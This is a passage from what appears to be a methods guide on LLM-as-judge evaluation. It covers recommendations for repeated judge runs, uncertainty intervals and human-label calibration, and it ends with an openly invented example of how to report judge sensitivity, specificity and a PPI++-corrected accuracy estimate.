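*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running each judge at least five times, reporting intervals for the flip rate, and stating which neighbouring systems in a ranking the data can separate. Fiedler's checklist adds the correction method, the source of the human labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. The last point matters because collecting more items doesn't reduce disagreement between judges, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows.

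A short paragraph can hold all of this. The following example uses invented results, with the same numbers as the comparison of correction methods above:

The judge, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, compared 1,000 answers from System X with reference answers on December 1–3, 2026. It was prompted to give its reasoning and then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" (Appendix A). It voted on each answer five times at temperature 1, each time in a fresh call, and the majority of the readable votes set the label. Twelve of the 5,000 votes, each on a different answer, were unreadable, but none caused a tie. Pairwise agreement between votes was 96%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92. Two people labelled a random 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 188 and settled the rest by discussion, calling 114 answers correct and 86 incorrect. The judge's majority label matched the human label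 on 97 of the 114 correct answers (sensitivity 85%, 95% interval 77% to 90%) and 83 of the 86 incorrect ones (specificity 97%, 95% interval 90% to 99%). The judge labelled 52.0% of all 1,000 answers correct. After correction with PPI++, System X's estimated accuracy is 58.6% (95% interval 53.9% to 63.3%). This interval reflects uncertainty from sampling answers and human labels, but not from the choice of judge or prompt.
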